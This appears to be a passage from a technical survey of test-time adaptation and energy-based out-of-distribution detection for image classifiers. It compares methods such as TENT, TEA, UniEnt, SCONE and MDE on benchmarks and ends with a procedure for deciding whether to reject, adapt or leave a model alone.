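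MITA is intended mainly for batches that mix different corruptions. In one test, 1 image in 200 had a different corruption from the rest. On the four pairs with dissimilar corruptions, average accuracy on the rare images was 60.5% without adaptation, 46.5% with BN Adapt, 52.5% with TENT, 57.0% with TEA and 66.5% with MITA. Statistics from a batch of foggy images do not suit the one image with a different distortion. The evidence is limited because each pair included only 50 rare images, so one image changes a pair's accuracy by two points. MEMO, which adapts the model to each image separately, did slightly better than MITA on the rare images (69.0%) but took at least 8.8 seconds per 200 images.

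In one of Yuan and colleagues' larger tests, MITA did worse than the unadapted model on the less common type of image, although they say it avoids falling below that model. When 10% of the images had an elastic distortion and the rest were foggy, MITA labelled 71.4% of the distorted images correctly, compared with 74.7% for the unadapted model. On the foggy images, MITA raised accuracy from 73.9% to 87.9%.

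### How adaptation fails

Short Langevin walks give biased samples, and the errors can accumulate over a long stream. TEA adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, but Langevin dynamics at TEA's step size of 0.1 requires about 0.32, so TEA's walks are close to plain gradient descent, like those of the joint energy-based model. On ImageNet-C, TEA's accuracy and calibration gradually worsened from batch to batch, which Han and colleagues attribute to this sampling error. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling is slow and unstable.

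Small or ordered batches cause a different problem. If a batch contains only cats, recomputing the normalisation statistics subtracts the features the cats share, which are the evidence that they are cats. Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100-C by varying how evenly the classes were spread across batches.

| Method | Classes nearly even | A few classes dominate each batch |
|---|---|---|
| BN Adapt | 61.44 | 45.61 |
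| TENT | 63.91 | 46.72 |
| TEA | 62.58 | 46.22 |
| CRETTA | 66.20 | 48.33 |

Every method lost between 15 and 18 points, so a better loss did not compensate for poor statistics. The problem is more severe with a batch of one. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs on ImageNet-C's foggy images. Their own method, OriTTA, which doesn't use energy, never collapsed. It computes a fixed target for each class from the source model before any test data arrive. During testing, it moves selected features towards the target of the predicted class and stores one input for each predicted class. If the model starts to misclassify these stored inputs, OriTTA resets it.

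Drift matters when conditions change and then change back. Han and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-100 network through five increasing levels of corruption, froze it, and tested it on clean images. With TEA, accuracy on clean images fell from 73.88% before the shift to 69.25% afterwards. With CRETTA, it rose from 73.97% to 75.70%, which supports the idea that comparing with a frozen source model prevents forgetting. CRETTA had a smaller advantage over TENT, which was slightly more accurate at the third and fourth corruption levels and 0.24 points less accurate at the fifth.

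Adaptation can also make confident errors look typical. Suppose the classifier gives a foggy photograph of a fox probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for fox and 0.02 for cat. A small gradient step on the logits, with step size η, lowers the photograph's energy by about 0.82η and raises the dog logit about eleven times as much as the fox logit. The photograph now looks more typical, but the label is still wrong. After enough such steps, an energy detector that would have flagged the photograph accepts it. The same can happen to a photograph of a badger, which belongs to none of the classes, if it is mixed in with the foggy dogs, since the loss lowers the energy of every test image. Recomputing the detector's threshold after each update would require held-out familiar images, and an engineer who has no source data may have none.

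## Deciding whether to reject, adapt or leave the model alone

When a batch of inputs has high energies, an engineer can reject the inputs or update the model until their energies fall. If a classifier has a class for dogs but none for badgers, a foggy photo of a dog and a photo of a badger can both have high energies, so the same stream may require adapting to the first and rejecting the second.

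### One batch with fog and a badger

Suppose the cat, dog and fox classifier flags every image with an energy score below 7. A batch contains a foggy photograph of a dog, with logits of 1, 6 and 1, and a photograph of a badger, with logits of 0, 5 and 3. An adaptation method lowers the energy of both images by taking gradient steps of size 1 directly on the logits.

| Steps taken | Dog's energy score | Badger's energy score | Badger's probability of "dog" |
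|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.01 | 5.13 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 6.99 | 5.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 7.98 | 6.84 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 8.98 | 7.80 | 0.99 |

The detector flags both images at first. After two steps it accepts the dog and still flags the badger, which is what the engineer wants. After three steps it also accepts the badger, which the model confidently labels "dog". The engineer cannot tell from the unlabelled batch that two steps was the right number. A new threshold of 8.5 would still separate the two images, but choosing it requires knowing which one is familiar. Yuan and colleagues' method, TEA, has the same problem because it lowers the energy of every test image.

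Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the damage on a real network. Each batch held 100 CIFAR-10 images and 100 SVHN house numbers, all with the same corruption. They adapted the network to fifteen corruptions in turn, each at the highest severity, without resetting it between corruptions. They used the adapted network's energy score as the detector.

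| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.73 | 77.89 | 79.45 |
| BN Adapt | 84.20 | 80.40 | 76.84 |
| TENT | 79.38 | 65.39 | 95.94 |
| TENT on presumed known images only | 85.04 | 81.80 | 68.89 |
| UniEnt | 84.31 | 92.28 | 36.74 |

TENT made the network worse at both tasks. After adaptation, the network's FPR95 is slightly worse than the 95% that random scores would give. TENT's entropy steps also tend to lower energy, which makes the house numbers look more typical. Gao and colleagues also attribute the decline to the house numbers distorting the normalisation statistics that the network recomputes from each batch.

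Gao and colleagues also report the open-set classification rate, which combines labelling known images correctly with rejecting unknown ones. On CIFAR-100-C, even with one unknown image (a house number) for every five known ones, TENT scored lower than BN Adapt, at 47.68 against 49.91. With equal numbers of each, TENT fell to 42.16 and BN Adapt to 47.10. The unadapted network stayed at about 40, so both methods still helped on this dataset, but TENT's training step undid part of the gain from the new normalization statistics.

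### Sorting the stream before adapting

UniEnt, the method in the last row of the table, sorts each batch before it trains:

1. Compute each image's features with a frozen copy of the source model, and find their highest cosine similarity to any class's weights in the last layer.
2. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the similarities in the batch, and presume that images in the higher curve belong to known classes.
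3. Lower the entropy of the predictions on the presumed known images and raise it on the others.

The direction of the features provides a second signal besides energy. Logits and energy scores grow with the length of the feature vector as well as its alignment to a class, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. Leaving the images presumed unknown out of TENT's loss raised AUROC from 65.39 to 81.80. Raising their entropy increased it to 92.28 but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Another loss term keeps the network from assigning every image to the same class.

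Energy alone would have separated known from unknown images poorly, even with the best possible threshold. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, used the true answers to find that threshold. It sorted 75% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C, 69% on CIFAR-100-C, 61% on TinyImageNet-C and 65% on ImageNet-C. Entropy did about as well. At 75% accuracy, about 50 images in a batch of 200 get the wrong treatment. If a foggy dog is sorted as unknown, adaptation flattens the model's correct prediction, and if a badger is sorted as known, the model can become confident that it is a dog.

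Zhao and colleagues' method, ROSETTA, therefore drops the entropy increase. It turns the features of presumed known images towards the average direction of their class and shortens the feature vectors of the other images. When added to TENT on CIFAR-10-C, it reached 84.34% accuracy and 93.75% AUROC, slightly above UniEnt on both. On ImageNet-C, its AUROC was only 57.35%, compared with 55.89% for BN Adapt.

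These rankings are fragile. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) reran the methods on the same CIFAR-10-C task with batches of 100 instead of 200. ROSETTA's AUROC was 85.06%, well below UniEnt's 92.15%, and EATA's was 55.43%, down from the 84.32% that Gao and colleagues had measured. The batch size may explain some of these differences.

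Hu and colleagues' method, UAPA, adds an evidence score to the cosine similarity. The score is the sum of the logits after a function has made them positive, and UAPA treats a small sum as a sign of an unknown class. Like energy, the score changes if the network adds a constant to every logit, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. UAPA's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 96.18%, but it fell to 85.40% without the cosine similarity and to 89.88% without the evidence score.

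House numbers look nothing like CIFAR's animals and vehicles, so Hu and colleagues also ran a harder test, treating 80% of the CIFAR classes as known and the rest as unknown. UAPA had the best AUROC at 64.30%, compared with 62.21% for UniEnt and 62.06% for BN Adapt. The second signal therefore adds almost nothing to recomputed normalisation statistics when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. UAPA still accepted 88% of the unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones.

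Another option is to correct the features without updating the model. TALOR, the method in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026), splits each feature vector into directions that strongly affect the logits and directions that barely affect them. It uses the weak directions to predict how far the shift has moved the features along the strong ones, subtracts that prediction and passes the result to the unchanged last layer. It estimates the correction separately for likely known and likely unknown images.

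TALOR sorts images by "tail energy", the squared length of the part of the scaled feature vector that barely affects the logits. This quantity is unrelated to E(x). On ImageNet-C with six sets of unknown images, TALOR scored 2.2 points higher than UniEnt on a combined measure of accuracy and detection, ran 2.5 times as fast and used 12% of the memory. On data without covariate shift, its accuracy stayed within half a point of the source model's, so adapting after a false alarm does little harm.

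*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) addresses detection. Its method, DART, re-estimates a pair of prototypes as the stream changes, and it still outperformed the other detectors when each batch mixed all 15 corruptions.

When labelled source data are available, the same problem is called universal domain adaptation, in which the source and target may not share all their classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) describes two examples. UAN uses domain similarity and prediction uncertainty to estimate which images belong to classes that both domains share, and it concentrates adaptation on those images. DANCE clusters neighbouring target images and uses entropy to align them with known classes or separate them from those classes.

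### Training on an unlabelled mixture

Bai and colleagues propose retraining the model with images collected after deployment. They treat these images as a mixture of familiar images, covariate-shifted images of known classes and images of unknown classes, with no labels marking each image's type.

The approach builds on WOODS, an earlier method that trains the network to give as many unlabelled images as possible an energy above zero, while allowing at most 5% of labelled images above zero and keeping classification accurate. Familiar images in the unlabelled set resemble the labelled ones, so they stay below zero while the unknown ones rise. But foggy images also differ from the labelled ones, so WOODS pushes many of them above zero too, which flattens their predictions.

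Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, requires the labelled images to have energies below a negative margin η instead of merely below zero. They justify this with a two-class classifier whose logits are f/2 and -f/2. An energy below η means that f is larger in size than 2 × (-η - log 2). Suppose every foggy image lies within a distance δ of some labelled image of the same class in feature space, and f changes by at most L per unit of distance. The fog then changes f by at most Lδ, so the label survives if:

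η < -log 2 - Lδ / 2

With L = 2 and δ = 3, the margin has to be below -3.69. Because this argument assumes the two logits are negatives of each other, the network can't meet the margin by adding the same constant to both. An ordinary classifier can do this, so the benefit has to be shown by experiment.

Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the labelled data. Half of the unlabelled mixture was CIFAR-10 with added noise and a tenth was SVHN house numbers. The margin was -10.

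| Method | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, clean images | FPR95, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.05 | 94.84 | 35.59 |
| Energy fine-tuning, whole mixture as outliers | 20.74 | 90.22 | 0.86 |
| WOODS | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 |
| SCONE | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 |

The second row shows the opposite error to TENT's. A model trained on the whole mixture as outliers detects house numbers very well but can no longer classify noisy photographs. SCONE restores the classification accuracy but detects house numbers somewhat less well. With SCONE's margin at -2, accuracy on noisy images was only 58.47%, with an FPR95 of 3.19%. Lowering the margin from -10 to -20 left accuracy about the same but raised FPR95 to 19.04%.

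SCONE's second signal is the labelled source data, and it relies on the assumption that shifted images of known classes lie close to that data. Badgers would also get low energies if their features were as close to those of the source dogs as the features of foggy dogs are. The unknown images in the mixture came from the same collection as those in the test, which is the most favourable case. Even so, SCONE accepted more cropped LSUN images than the ordinary classifier's energy score did (10.23% against 8.26%) and only slightly fewer Places365 images (37.56% against 40.14%).

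### Estimating accuracy from a batch's energies

Before choosing a remedy, the engineer would like to know how badly the model is doing. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) posed the problem of estimating a classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled test set. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, do it with a statistic they call meta-distribution energy (MDE). For N images it simplifies to:

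MDE = log Σ_i exp(E(x_i)) - average of E(x_i)

Adding a constant to every energy leaves the MDE unchanged, so it measures the spread of the energies and not their level. Four images with energies of -10 have an MDE of log 4, or 1.39. If the energies are -10, -10, -6 and -4, the MDE is 3.63, and the image at -4 contributes most of the log-sum-exp term. The MDE also grows with log N, where N is the number of images, so comparing sets of different sizes requires a correction.

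To turn the statistic into an accuracy, the engineer follows these steps:

1. Corrupt a labelled test set in many ways, and record the classifier's accuracy and MDE on each version.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from MDE.
3. Compute the MDE of the unlabelled images and read the accuracy off the line.

Across the corrupted sets, MDE explained most of the variation in accuracy, with an R² of 0.973 for CIFAR-10 and 0.960 for ImageNet, but only 0.680 for MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. New collections without artificial corruption are a more useful test. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points.

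| Model trained on | Average softmax confidence | Average energy | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.61 | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.90 | 3.23 | 2.15 |
| MNLI | 16.08 | 7.23 | 5.76 |

Most of the improvement over softmax confidence comes from using energy at all, and MDE improves on average energy by one or two points. Peng, Zou and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the link with accuracy, but it assumes a temperature close to zero, while their experiments worked best at 1. No theorem could guarantee the link for every classifier, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the prediction.

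The relation between MDE and accuracy can fail completely. In the earlier example of two rotated classes, the MDE is the same at every angle, although accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. Severe class imbalance also makes the estimate less accurate, and the error grew sharply once the rarest class had at most a fifth as many images as the most common one. The method also assumes that every image belongs to a known class. A few badger images with high energies would raise the MDE much as thick fog does, and those with low energies would go unnoticed. Finally, the fitted line applies only to the network that produced it, so an engineer who adapts the model has to fit a new one.

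Average energy has also been used to decide whether to start from a different model. *ETran* (Gholami, Akbari and colleagues, 2023) ranks pretrained models for fine-tuning partly by the average energy score of the new dataset, computed over each model's features instead of its logits. This compares energies between networks, and a network with 2,048 features has an advantage of log 4, or 1.39, over one with 512 if all the features are zero. ETran also uses a score based on labelled target data, so its results don't show how well energy alone would rank the models.

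### A decision procedure

The methods above suggest an order of work, although none of these studies tests the whole sequence.

| Step | Question | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare energies | Has the batch shifted? | Good for known classes, on whole test sets rather than single batches |
| 2. Check a second signal | Are the classes known? | Good for house numbers, weak for similar classes |
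| 3. Label a small sample | Are the labels right, and do they apply? | None in this role; it rests on sampling statistics |
| 4. Reject, adapt or wait | What should happen to the inputs and the model? | Separate tests of each action, none of the rule for choosing |

The engineer compares the batch's energies with a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images. In a batch of 200 familiar images, it should flag about 10, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in fewer than one batch in 200. If the count is ordinary, the engineer can leave the model alone and flag individual images as usual. The labels could still be wrong, so step 3 is worth doing from time to time.

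If the count is high, the engineer checks a second signal by computing each image's cosine similarity to the class weights with a frozen copy of the source model. Two peaks in the distribution of similarities suggest a mixture of known and unknown classes. A single peak doesn't rule out unknown classes, because those that resemble known ones don't form a peak of their own.

A person can label a small sample, such as 50 images chosen at random, by recording whether each belongs to a known class and whether the model classified it correctly. If all 50 belong to known classes, the share of unknown images is below 6% with 95% confidence. If the model classified 40 of them correctly, its accuracy is about 80%, with a standard error of 5.7 points.

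**Reject, adapt or wait.** The action depends on what the sample shows:

- If most of the images belong to unknown classes, flag the batch and don't update the model.
- If nearly all belong to known classes and most labels are right, adapt a copy of the model. If most labels are wrong, wait and collect more labels, because adaptation without labels tends to reinforce the model's mistakes.
- If the batch is a mixture, adapt only on images that look known, reject those that look unknown and hold back the rest. For their three-way split of unlabelled images by energy, Peng and colleagues set both thresholds at quantiles of the labelled images' scores.

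The engineer should keep the frozen model until the adapted copy has proved better on the labelled sample, which must not be used for adaptation. Only images that exactly one of the two models gets right matter for this comparison. If there are six such images and the adapted copy gets all of them right, the chance of that result would be one in 64 if the models were equally good. With only three, the chance would be one in eight, so the engineer should label more images before keeping the update.
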